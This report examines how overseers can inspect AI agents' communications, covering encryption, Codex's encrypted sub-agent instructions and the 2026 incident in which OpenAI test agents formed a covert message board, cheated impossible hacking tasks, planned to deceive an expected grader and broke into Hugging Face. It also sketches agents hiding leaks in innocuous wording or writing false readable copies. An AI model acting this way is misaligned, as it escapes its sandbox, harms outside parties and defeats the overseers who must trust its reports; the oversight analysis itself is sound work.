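# Oversight of AI agents whose communications cannot be inspected

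## How AI agents communicate and where an overseer can look

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, running code and sending messages. It may exchange instructions, files and results with other agents and with outside services such as websites and databases. An overseer is any party responsible for watching the agent. This can be the provider (the company that runs the model behind the agent), the operator (the person or organisation that puts the agent to work), the owner of the network or a regulator. An inspection requirement is a rule that an agent's communications must be readable, recorded or checkable by some overseer. Whether such a rule can work depends on how the messages travel and where they exist in a form that people can read.

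The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, describes oversight as auditing models before deployment, monitoring their behaviour in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Monitoring and investigation both need evidence of what an agent did, and much of that evidence is in its communications. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) calls an agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. The paper's tests of new models indicate that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

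### Agents and their channels

Most current agents combine a large language model, which produces text, with a program that turns some of that text into actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this program the harness and describes a loop of three steps. The model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome, which the harness feeds back to it as new input. The harness often runs on the operator's computer and the model in the provider's data centre, so a good deal of an agent's traffic passes between the two.

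A model without tools can only suggest steps for a person to carry out. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) says the user becomes the model's hands. With tools, the model writes a short structured request, called a tool call, and the harness executes it. Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits when it released the July 2026 version. The sample request in that announcement calls a tool named "search" with the query "otters", and a person who can see the text can follow it without training.

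An MCP message can go over the web to a remote server or straight to another program on the same machine. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) treats the two routes as equally standard. A message that stays on the machine never crosses a network, so the network's owner can't inspect it. Agents can also communicate through ordinary web requests, fetching a page, filling in a form or uploading a file much as a browser would.

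A main agent can also delegate work to a sub-agent, a fresh instance of a model with its own instructions and its own record of the work, and wait for its report. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, supports this and has an experimental feature called agent teams, whose members write to each other directly. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each member's mailbox is a text file on the user's own computer, and Claude Code reports a message as sent only after writing it to that file. Agents from different organisations need something more formal, such as the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). A2A treats each agent as opaque, so agents exchange messages without sharing their memory or tools.

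Agents can pass information to each other without communicating directly, as when one edits a document and another later reads it. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, had not yet seen one deliberately connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols, but they noted that agents working for different employees could interact through shared documents, calendars and code. Members of a Claude Code team normally work on one copy of the project's files, unless the user divides the files among them, as Anthropic recommends to prevent conflicting edits. A cache, which stores earlier answers so that a program doesn't have to ask twice, can also connect agents, because an agent that can influence what goes into it can pass information to every agent that reads from it.

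A channel is anything through which one agent can pass information to another, whether or not anybody built it for messages. A covert channel is one that nobody designed or approved for communication. Reid and colleagues use "link" in much the same broad sense, and they argue that the boundary a link crosses matters most for governance. An organisation controls its own internal links. Contracts or platform rules can govern a link between organisations. A link to an unknown agent on the open web may have no governance at all.

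### What encryption hides, and why agents need it

Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into a scrambled one that only someone with the right key can unscramble. The key is a number, and the cipher is the procedure that uses it. In a simple cipher, the key might be 3. The sender moves each letter three places along the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "fdw". An eavesdropper can break this cipher in at most 25 guesses. A modern key has at least 128 binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, far too many to try.

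In this kind of encryption, called symmetric, both sides need the same key, so two computers that have never communicated before must agree on one while strangers may be listening. *Key Concepts in Encryption*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also describes asymmetric encryption, which uses a pair of keys, a public one that the owner hands out and a private one that the owner keeps. Web connections use related arithmetic to agree on a shared key. Suppose both computers start from the public numbers 5 and 23. Computer A picks the secret number 6, calculates 5⁶, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. Computer B picks 15, does the same with 5¹⁵ and sends 19. A then raises 19 to the power 6, B raises 8 to the power 15, and each divides by 23. Both get the remainder 2, which is their shared key. A listener has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19, but neither secret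 number. With numbers this small, the listener could find the secrets by trying every possibility. Real connections use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent calculation on geometric curves, and no published method recovers those secrets on an ordinary computer in any practical time.

An attacker who sits between the two computers can defeat this scheme by running one exchange with A and another with B, and reading everything that passes. Certificates prevent this by tying a website's name to its public key. Each certificate carries the digital signature of a certificate authority, an organisation that makers of browsers and operating systems trust to check who controls a site. The connecting computer breaks off if it doesn't find a valid signature. Anyone who can add an authority to a computer's trusted list can therefore impersonate any website to that computer, and many companies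 do this to inspect their employees' traffic.

Transport Layer Security (TLS) combines these parts, and every web address that begins with "https" relies on it. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard, gives its purpose as preventing eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery. TLS protects a single connection, so a server that relays a message decrypts it and encrypts it again for the next connection. EFF cautions that the relaying computers may be able to read the message. End-to-end encryption prevents this because only the endpoints can decrypt the message. An endpoint is the machine or program at either end of a channel, where messages exist as plaintext.

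Neither method conceals that a communication took place. Metadata are the facts about a communication other than its content, such as who took part, when, how often, and how much data they sent. Oregon State University's *Protecting Your Communications*, a textbook chapter, makes this distinction for web browsing, where encryption protects the content but leaves the metadata exposed. A network owner who cannot read the content can still record that a particular laptop sent 40 kilobytes to a particular server at 3:02, and can usually record the name of the site.

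Encryption can hinder an overseer, but agents need it for much the same reasons banks do. They carry passwords and access tokens, and under A2A they send these credentials in the header of each request. On an unencrypted connection, any machine along the route could copy a token and act in the agent's name. Encryption also protects against tampering, which is worse for an agent than for a human reader because an agent may act on an altered page or message within seconds, with nobody checking. The messages also contain a lot of personal information about other people, which is why A2A's guidance to developers mentions European and American privacy law, including the American rules on health records. The protocol requires encrypted connections in production but only recommends checking the other side's certificate. This is odd, because without that check an agent could have an encrypted connection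 to an impostor, who could read its messages.

### One delegated task

Suppose an employee of a small manufacturer asks an agent for a supplier's current price for a pump. The harness runs on the employee's laptop, and the model runs on its provider's servers. The main agent gives the job to a sub-agent, which logs in to the supplier's website, reads the price and reports back. TLS protects every connection.

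| What passes | Who can read it | What the manufacturer's network shows |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request to the main agent | Laptop, provider | A connection to the provider |
| The main agent's instructions to the sub-agent | Laptop, provider | More traffic with the provider |
| The sub-agent's login and page request | Laptop, supplier, and the provider (except for a password that the harness fills in by itself) | A connection to the supplier's site |
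| The page with the price | Supplier, laptop, then the provider | The time and size of the reply |
| The sub-agent's report to the main agent | Laptop, provider | More traffic with the provider |

Every message between the two agents goes through the provider, even though both agents seem to run on the laptop. The main agent's model produces the instructions on the provider's servers, and the harness receives them and sends them back as input to the sub-agent's model. A model cannot process text that is still encrypted, so the provider has access to the plaintext as long as the model runs on its machines. Encrypting messages between two such agents can therefore shut out the operator or the network owner, but ordinarily not the provider. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early statement of the whole problem, bases its proposals on this fact. It notes that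 the company running an agent sees the agent's inputs and outputs by default, while an outside service sees only the part that concerns it. In the example, the supplier learns only that someone logged in and looked at a pump.

Small changes to this example change who can read the plaintext. If the sub-agent writes a script that checks five hundred product pages and prints the lowest price, the provider sees the script and the answer but not the five hundred requests, which pass only between the laptop and the supplier. If the harness runs in the provider's cloud instead of on the laptop, the operator sees only what the provider chooses to display. If the operator downloads the model and runs it on its own hardware, the provider sees none of the plaintext.

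### Four reasons a message goes unread

Encryption is the obvious reason an overseer cannot read a message. The overseer has the encrypted message but not the key. The network owner is in this position in every row of the table, and the operator can end up in it too, as with the messages between agents that OpenAI now encrypts in its coding agent, Codex.

A message may also be in a compressed or machine format. The overseer has the whole message but cannot understand it, because the agents have exchanged strings of numbers or a shorthand that no person has learned. The overseer needs a translation and some reason to trust it. A decryption key would not help, because the message is not encrypted. Reid and colleagues list communication that drifts until humans cannot understand it among the risks of systems with many agents.

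An agent can hide a message in ordinary text, a technique called steganography. An overseer who reads every word will still miss the message, because the words look harmless and the information is in how the agent chose or arranged them.

Finally, messages are often readable, with nothing hidden in them, but go unread because no overseer knows the channel exists or has time for it. The message board behind the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, is one example. The Claude Code mailboxes are a harmless one. They are stored as plain text in the team's folder, which the program deletes when the session ends, so an operator who wants to read the messages the next day has to look for them in other records. This is the only one of the four conditions that an overseer can fix without advances in cryptography or in the understanding of models, provided someone has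 listed the channels.

A remedy for one of these conditions does not fix the others. Giving an overseer the decryption keys does not expose messages hidden by steganography, and a law against encrypted agent traffic does not cause anyone to monitor a folder that nobody was checking.

### Where an overseer can look

An overseer can look at the endpoints, on the path between them, or on the provider's servers. The provider's servers are also endpoints, but it helps to treat them separately because a different party controls them and sees different things there.

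The operator can see nearly everything at the endpoint, the machine where the harness runs, including instructions, tool calls, replies, files, and the script's five hundred requests. An endpoint log is a plaintext record of messages and actions made on that machine. The log is vulnerable because the agent works on the same machine and may have permission to change or delete files, possibly including the log.

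On the path, a network owner can see the metadata of everything that crosses the network, whichever company's model is behind it, but must decrypt the traffic to read its content. Some agent traffic now carries labels meant to be read on the path. Since July 2026, an MCP request over the web must repeat the method and the tool name in its headers, so that a gateway need not parse the body. A gateway is a server that passes requests along and can refuse them. For the sample request, the headers would show that an agent had called "search", but not that it had searched for otters. The headers travel inside the TLS connection, so only a gateway where that connection ends can see them. The body remains authoritative, according to Model Context Protocol, and each transport that copies fields into headers must define how to reject a request in which the two disagree. A gateway that uses the headers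 without parsing the body therefore relies on the receiving server to check that they match.

The provider has the widest view because its servers handle requests from many customers. It could notice a thousand agents making the same odd request, which no single operator could. There are too many requests for people to read, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual solution as having one advanced AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning, alongside traditional network monitoring. But the provider cannot see traffic that does not pass through the model, or any activity of a model that other people run themselves.

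Chan and colleagues proposed three kinds of visibility measure for these positions. They defined visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used.

Agent identifiers mark an output as coming from an agent, or from one particular agent. The marker could be a line in the header of a website request or a watermark on an image, though a determined user may be able to remove the watermark. An identifier can point to an "agent card" that records the underlying system, the agent's permissions and goals, and the people responsible for it. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a regulator who receives reports of a financial scam matches the identifier on the transactions to a card and asks the company running the agent to investigate it or shut it down. Identifiers do not reveal the content of a message, so they are compatible with encryption. They depend on cooperation,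 because an agent can bypass a website's official interface and use the site as a human visitor would. Chan and colleagues suggested that services such as banks could refuse agents that lack an identifier.

Real-time monitoring examines activity as it happens and can stop it. It suits clear rules, such as spending limits or a ban on sending out certain data, because the monitor has to decide at once. Some harms appear only in aggregate. Agents that collude on prices may each look blameless, so a monitor would have to compare them. Monitoring doesn't require storing what is monitored. The paper likens it to a chat filter that deletes abuse without storing conversations, and notes that cloud companies already offered business customers "no-logging" terms on this basis, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. During a test of hacking ability in 2026, AISI found that agents with internet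 access took sustained action against real people outside their task. It paused its riskiest tests of this kind. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls among the changes made before the tests resumed.

After a harm occurs, investigators can use activity logs to trace it to an agent and to the choices of its user, and can combine logs from several agents to see how a fault spread. Chan and colleagues point out that some effects surface only after an agent has stopped running, so its logs may have to be kept long after that. This makes logs the most intrusive of the three measures. Once agents run people's errands, information about the agents amounts to information about the people, so Chan and colleagues recommended limiting how many records investigators see and in how much detail.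 They did not call for immediate adoption of any of the measures. Kolt (2026), a law professor who co-wrote the paper, has since made visibility a principle of governing agents, alongside inclusivity and liability, and argues that it needs new technical and legal infrastructure.

### Four tests for an inspection requirement

The first question about any oversight requirement is whether the people it binds can comply. Network owners can't read all agent traffic, even if a rule requires it, where they don't hold the encryption keys. Operators could more easily comply with a rule to keep a log, because software like Claude Code already saves most of the required records to disk.

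A simple filter or a log can catch an agent that is merely faulty. If the sub-agent in the pump example misread its instructions and pasted the manufacturer's customer list into the supplier's enquiry form, it would not try to hide this. A filter could block the message, and anyone who read the log would find it.

An agent that deliberately hides what it sends is harder to catch. Training may have rewarded it for outputs that get past monitors, or an attacker may have taken control of it through text planted on a web page. Such an agent could leak the same customer list a few names at a time, coded into the wording of polite questions about pumps. The log would contain every question, but a reviewer could read them all and find nothing wrong.

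Finally, the requirement should be judged by the new risk it creates. A complete log of the task contains the customer list and perhaps the supplier's password, and they stay there for as long as the log must be kept. A device that decrypts a company's traffic holds the plaintext of everything that passes through it, so anyone who breaks into the device can read that traffic too.

A requirement that helps catch faulty agents but not those that deliberately hide what they are doing may still be worthwhile, since a leaked customer list does the same damage whether or not anyone meant to leak it. But then its supporters have to defend it as protection against faults and weigh the new risk against that smaller benefit.

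## Encrypted messages between agents in OpenAI's Codex

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. Its harness runs on a developer's computer, where it edits files and runs commands, while the model runs on OpenAI's servers. For a large job, the main agent can start sub-agents, send them further instructions, wait for their results and close them, as OpenAI's *Subagents* describes. One sub-agent might revise part of a program while another writes the tests. Until June 2026, the developer could read the main agent's instructions to each sub-agent in a log on the same computer. On 5 June, OpenAI merged a change into Codex's published code that replaced those instructions with encrypted text. The developer, or the developer's employer, is the operator here, and OpenAI is the provider.

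### The route of an encrypted instruction

TLS already protected the connection between the developer's computer and OpenAI. The new encryption is a further layer inside that connection. *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026) follows an instruction through it:

1. The main agent's model, on OpenAI's servers, writes an instruction for a sub-agent.
2. The Responses API, the interface through which programs use OpenAI's models, encrypts the instruction and sends it to Codex on the developer's computer.
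3. Codex saves the encrypted text in its log without decrypting it.
4. To start the sub-agent, Codex sends the same encrypted text back to the API.
5. The API decrypts it and gives the plaintext to the sub-agent's model.

Before the change, the log might have contained the line "Review the authentication changes and report regressions." The same field now holds an unreadable string. The developer's computer carries the message between parts of OpenAI's service but has no key to decrypt it, so OpenAI can read the message and the operator cannot. *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* (2026) distinguishes this design from end-to-end encryption in the usual sense, which prevents the company running the service from reading messages.

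The part of Codex that runs on the developer's computer is open source, so anyone can check how it handles encrypted messages. This code cannot recover the plaintext, and a separate change removed the on-screen preview of encrypted tasks. OpenAI's servers encrypt and decrypt the messages, and the server code is not public.

### Records lost and models affected

The encryption covers three tools that an agent uses to start a sub-agent, send a message to an existing one, or assign it more work. The text of these messages disappeared from the session history, the traces that developers use to study performance, and the main agent's display in the terminal. Developers can still see which commands the sub-agent ran, what they printed, which files it changed, and what result it returned.

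The gap matters most when something goes wrong, such as when a sub-agent deletes a file it should have kept. The log shows the deletion, but the developer can't tell whether the main agent ordered it or the sub-agent misread a sensible instruction, and the two faults need different fixes. The developer also can't review the instruction, or have a local program screen it for dangerous requests, before the sub-agent acts on it.

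Codex already received the model's reasoning from OpenAI in encrypted form, along with the compressed record that replaces the earlier part of a long conversation. *Codex Is Still Open Source* distinguishes both from encrypted instructions between agents, because reasoning is part of one model's work on its answer, while an instruction sets another agent to work. This distinction is sensible for oversight because an instruction is closer to a tool call than to a thought, and Codex still logs its other tool calls in readable form.

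The set of models that encrypt their instructions has changed several times. In July, forced encryption applied to Sol and Terra, the two larger versions of GPT-5.6, while the smallest, Luna, still used the older, readable system, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. The setting that turns encryption off had no effect on Sol and Terra because a model catalogue that OpenAI distributes with Codex overrode it. For a time the setting also had no effect on GPT-5.5, but OpenAI apparently moved that model back to the readable system. Operators therefore lost the readable record of instructions for the models they were most likely to choose for complicated work with many sub-agents. Several developers also reported that sub-agents never received their tasks because decryption failed, in some cases even when both agents used the same model.

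OpenAI offers a similar feature to developers who build their own software on its API. The guide to that feature, *Multi-agent*, covered only the GPT-5.6 models in July. By November 2026, OpenAI had added GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the guide still described messages between agents as encrypted. In its sample record, the main agent's instruction and the sub-agent's reply appear as strings that begin "enc_", but the names of the sender, the recipient and the task are readable. Summaries of the model's reasoning, which could also give a developer clues, are not available with the feature. Sub-agents can start sub-agents of their own, to any depth, and all of them can use the same tools as the main agent. An encrypted instruction can therefore pass down several levels to an agent that still has those tools.

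### OpenAI's silence and outsiders' guesses

OpenAI did not explain the encryption when it published the change or in its November guide. *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* cites one comment from the company, reported by the trade publication InfoWorld in July, that the protocol "remains under development".

Outsiders most often suggest that OpenAI encrypts the messages to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Examples of a strong model dividing up a job and delegating the parts would be useful training data. The Decoder considers a privacy explanation just as plausible. OpenAI's API already encrypts some intermediate material so that the customer's computer can hold it between requests and OpenAI needn't store the plaintext. Others have suggested that OpenAI wants to protect the prompts that coordinate its agents, or to stop anyone from altering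 a message as it passes through the developer's computer.

OpenAI has confirmed none of these explanations, but some fit the facts better than others. Privacy would explain keeping the text off OpenAI's servers, but not why the customer can't read it, since the older system also kept the text on the customer's computer, in readable form. Protecting the coordinating prompts is a weak explanation, at least for the API feature, because the guide prints the standing instructions that OpenAI gives to every agent. Preventing distillation would explain why customers can't read the text, because a rival could be a customer. It would also match how OpenAI treats reasoning. OpenAI's reason for encrypting the messages determines which remedies it could accept.

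Coding agents can delegate tasks to each other without this kind of encryption. Anthropic's Claude Code stores agents' mailboxes as plain text files, so delegated tasks remain readable on the operator's machine.

### Issue 28058 and the readable copy

On 13 June, Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, filed a bug report about the change as issue 28058 on GitHub, where OpenAI publishes Codex's code. The report's title, *Regression*, is a programming term for an update that breaks something that used to work, in this case a readable record of tasks. The report was still open in late July, and OpenAI had given no timetable for a fix.

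Remizov proposed keeping the encryption and adding a readable copy. The main agent would fill in two fields each time it delegated a task. The first would hold the message for the sub-agent, and the API would encrypt and deliver this message as it does now. The second would hold the task in plaintext, which Codex would save in the local history and traces without sending it to the sub-agent. Codex would reject any delegation that left the second field empty. A limit of 8 KiB per communication, about 8,000 characters of English, would keep the logs from growing too large.

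He also wrote a working version in a fork, a modified copy of Codex's code. It offers three modes: encryption only, encryption with a readable copy, and plaintext. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (2026) reports that the fork shows readable text in the main agent's record while the sub-agent still receives only the encrypted message. An operator can therefore have a readable record without giving up encrypted delivery, and this requires only a modest change to Codex itself.

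The proposal would help with ordinary faults. In the case of the deleted file, the developer could read the copy to see whether the main agent had asked for the deletion. The proposal would also restore a record for companies that must keep one, including those with logging duties under EU law. The copy might contain passwords or customers' names, but the log already holds commands and their output, so the added risk on a single computer is small. The risk grows if a company gathers the logs from all its computers into one archive.

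Nothing guarantees that the copy matches the encrypted message. The main agent's model writes both, and Codex can't compare them because it can't decrypt the message. Checking that the second field isn't empty doesn't show that the copy is accurate. Even a model with no tendency to deceive could shorten the copy and leave out the detail that caused the fault. For example, it could reasonably summarize "delete everything in the test folder" as "tidy up the test files", but a developer looking for the cause of a deletion would need the original wording.

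A model could easily hide its instructions on purpose by encrypting "send the customer list to this address" and writing "ask the supplier for a price" in the copy. The operator might still notice the list going out, since the log of the sub-agent's actions remains readable. But the sub-agent would then be blamed for disobeying a harmless instruction, so the false copy could be worse for an investigator than having no copy.

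OpenAI could fix this by making the copy itself. The API has the plaintext when it encrypts the message, so it could return the same words in both forms, and the match would no longer depend on the model. The operator would still have to trust OpenAI, but it already relies on OpenAI to deliver the right instruction to the sub-agent. This would be an easy change if OpenAI encrypts the messages to prevent tampering, because the sub-agent would still act only on the encrypted version. If the purpose is to prevent distillation, any accurate plaintext copy would defeat it, and OpenAI would have a commercial reason to refuse.

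Operators who can't wait have partial substitutes. They can use Luna, which is somewhat less capable, or edit the catalogue on their own computer to make Codex use the older system, though this may stop working if OpenAI withdraws that system. They can also tell the main agent to write a summary of each task to a file before delegating it, but the agent may not comply, and the summary has the same weakness as Remizov's copy.

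### Who holds the key

The dispute over Codex concerns one of several ways to distribute keys. The table compares three of them, assuming that the agents' models run on a provider's servers.

| Who holds the key | What the provider can read | What the operator can read | What an investigator needs a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider alone | Every message | Names of sender, recipient and task | The provider's help, and a key or copy that it has kept |
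| The operator | Whatever its models write or receive | Every message between its own agents | The stored messages and the operator's key |
| Only the endpoints | Whatever its models write or receive | Messages at its own endpoint | A plaintext copy that one endpoint has kept |

When only the provider holds the key, it can watch for misuse across all its customers, and a thief who steals a developer's log learns little from the encrypted parts. But the operator is responsible for what its agents do without being able to see what they were told. An outside regulator could collect the encrypted messages from the operator but would still need the provider to decrypt them.

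An operator that runs its own messaging between agents can hold the key itself. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, covers this arrangement and rates the risk of going without such protection as high. It recommends signing messages as well as encrypting them. A message that waits in a queue after its TLS connection has ended needs a signature of its own, which the receiving agent should check before acting. AWS also warns against sharing one key among all agents. If each group of agents that trust each other has a separate key, someone who steals one key can read only that group's messages.

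This arrangement is the easiest of the three for an operator to audit, because the operator can decrypt an old message without asking anyone. Unlike in key escrow, no third party has a copy of the key. Codex's built-in messages do not allow this arrangement because OpenAI encrypts them. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* suggests writing separate software to coordinate Codex agents. This would let a developer control how the instructions travel and what the log contains, but it takes work that the built-in feature was meant to save.

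### End-to-end encryption between organisations

When two agents work for different parties, such as two businesses, or a citizen and a public body, neither the provider nor a single operator is an obvious choice to hold the key. *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026) proposes that only the endpoints should hold it. The proposal extends A2A, the protocol for agents from different organisations, and builds on Messaging Layer Security (MLS), an existing internet standard for encrypted conversations among two or more members.

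The security case is that TLS leaves a message readable at every gateway, broker or hosting company where a connection ends, and two businesses negotiating a contract may not want to trust them all. In Chapman's design, each agent has a public and a private key, and its identifier contains the public one. To open a conversation, the first agent fetches the second agent's published key material and checks that it matches the second agent's identifier. It then sends an invitation from which the second agent can work out the shared secrets. The messages travel over A2A in encrypted form, so only the endpoints and the size and timing of the messages are visible to the carrier.

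MLS also replaces its keys during a conversation. A thief who steals today's keys can't use them to read last week's messages, a property called forward secrecy. Later replacements can also stop the thief from reading new messages.

Each encrypted message contains a signed envelope that includes the message's purpose and may include an expiry date. The receiving agent must verify the signature, confirm that the signer is the sender, and reject any message that has expired, that it has already accepted, or whose purpose it does not allow. If the agent accepted repeats, an attacker could resend a genuine payment order.

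The signature is useful to an overseer. If a supplier's agent quotes a price for a pump and the supplier later denies it, the manufacturer can show the signed message to a court, which can check it using only the identifier, even if the supplier's service has closed. Remizov's readable copy can't be checked this way. But the signature proves only that the holder of a particular key signed the message, so the manufacturer would also need evidence that the key belonged to the supplier.

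Chapman acknowledges that a receiver can ignore the stated purpose once it has decrypted a message. According to the draft, the signed record "converts an undetectable breach into an attributable one". That is too generous, because the record shows what the receiver agreed to but not whether it broke the agreement, so someone has to discover the misuse before it can be attributed. The design is also new. Chapman published it as an individual draft, which the internet's standards body has not endorsed, and the only implementation runs in a small public network.

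A provider that hosts the model can read even end-to-end encrypted messages, because the model needs the plaintext. To keep their conversation private, both businesses would have to run their models on their own hardware. CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* raises a related problem for conversations between people: a person may not be able to protect an encrypted chat if the other participant lets an AI assistant read it.

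Where both businesses run their own models, an investigator depends entirely on what they chose to save. Forward secrecy protects old messages from investigators as well as thieves, so a regulator that had recorded all the encrypted traffic and later seized both agents' current keys still could not read those messages. An inspection requirement for such agents would have to make at least one endpoint save the plaintext when the messages are exchanged.

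## The message board behind the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had placed each agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and intended it to work alone. About 1,200 of the agents found one another anyway and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days through a software package store they could all reach. About 700 joined the attack. OpenAI owned the store and needed no key to read the messages, most of which were in abbreviated English.

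Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's own technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both dated 26 August. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote the latter with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### Notes in a package store

Agents that write and run software often need to install packages of ready-made code. To keep its test agents off the open internet, OpenAI gave them an internal package store running Artifactory, a commercial product. Many agents shared one login. On 12 May, an agent in a training run was missing a file and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began to leave their own. According to OpenAI, the agents did not exploit a security flaw to do this.

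Any store can become a channel, whatever its official purpose, if one agent can write to it and another can read the result. An overseer can therefore look for channels by listing every store the agents can reach and who can write to or read each one. The list has to include traces that agents leave unintentionally. METR found that agents could see one another's package downloads in the store before they started to communicate, which is how some of them realised that other agents were present.

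Training probably encouraged the agents to communicate through improvised channels. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they carried this habit over. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about level, but serious cases, such as passing on data that agents weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply.

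Staff came across the board at least twice before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using it and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network, and responders traced the scanning to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

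A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the store, which went down late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage found that someone had gained administrator rights over the store. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and, on 6 July, switched to a rebuilt store with tighter limits on what agents could request. The rebuilt store started empty, so agents could no longer find the old messages. By OpenAI's own account, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the board existed or why it mattered. The removal of the board was a side effect of repairing the compromised server. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026), based on a conference talk by OpenAI researchers, instead describes engineers shutting the board down.

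### From the new board to Hugging Face

Testing resumed on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents. By the afternoon of 8 July, some had found another way to pass notes through the rebuilt store. The board that most of them came to use started late that evening. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which had trained while the earlier board was in use. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

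The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task requires an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. Some of the flaws can't be used to do this, which makes those tasks impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have not been solved by any model, and that these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

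Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the investigating team, says that they had a universal cheat within four hours. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag the wrong way. OpenAI had no such grader, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive the grader they expected, and METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for clues about how it worked.

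On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, an agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data. That day, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

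Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged odd activity by accounts connected to the package store, where agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems, and responders began to stop the tests. They did not connect this activity with Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible a week after the attack ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alerts as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

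### Readable messages without a reader

The first message on the main board read, after a two-letter prefix, "HELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The sender wanted ideas for a task called PhaseOne, in which the specified flaw led nowhere. An outsider would need that explanation, but other agents understood the message at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same model doing similar work. Some messages were clear without explanation, such as "CONFIRMED_PERMANENT_DO_NOT_DUPLICATE_ANYONE_TEST", which agents posted after another agent tried a risky experiment and never came back.

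Files were harder to read than messages because they were split into fragments, which a reader would have had to put back together. Of the board's roughly 1.2 million entries, more than a million were fragments of about 6,000 files. METR decoded about 4,500 of these files. The remaining entries included some 63,000 ordinary messages. Agents encrypted at least one stolen archive before uploading it to a public Hugging Face page, but they generally did not encrypt their messages to each other. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages. At least 19 posted public keys, and they signed 429 messages. Signing leaves the text readable, so it would have made an overseer's work easier.

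Someone reading the board would have had time to act, because almost 19 hours passed between the posting of the Hugging Face credentials and the first disclosure of private data. Suspicious material would also have been easy to find. METR and an OpenAI researcher sampled the other entries in that part of the store, and fewer than 5% looked like ordinary package traffic.

The agents made little effort to hide from people. METR found that they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but seldom about avoiding human notice. None of them reported the others to a human, though between three and six considered it. Some thought reporting was not their task, while others saw no way to do it. An overseer could at least provide an address for such reports, although these agents did not look for one.

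Nobody was responsible for monitoring the store. OpenAI had monitored agents' reasoning for some time, but mainly in its own coding work, and neither the team that saw the board in May nor the responders who identified it in June arranged for anyone to follow it. The alerts that did reach responders came from side effects such as network scanning, an overloaded server and unusual account activity, all of which are metadata that can serve as an alarm.

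### The investigation as a test of oversight after the fact

The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. The scope excluded the earlier use of message boards in training and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

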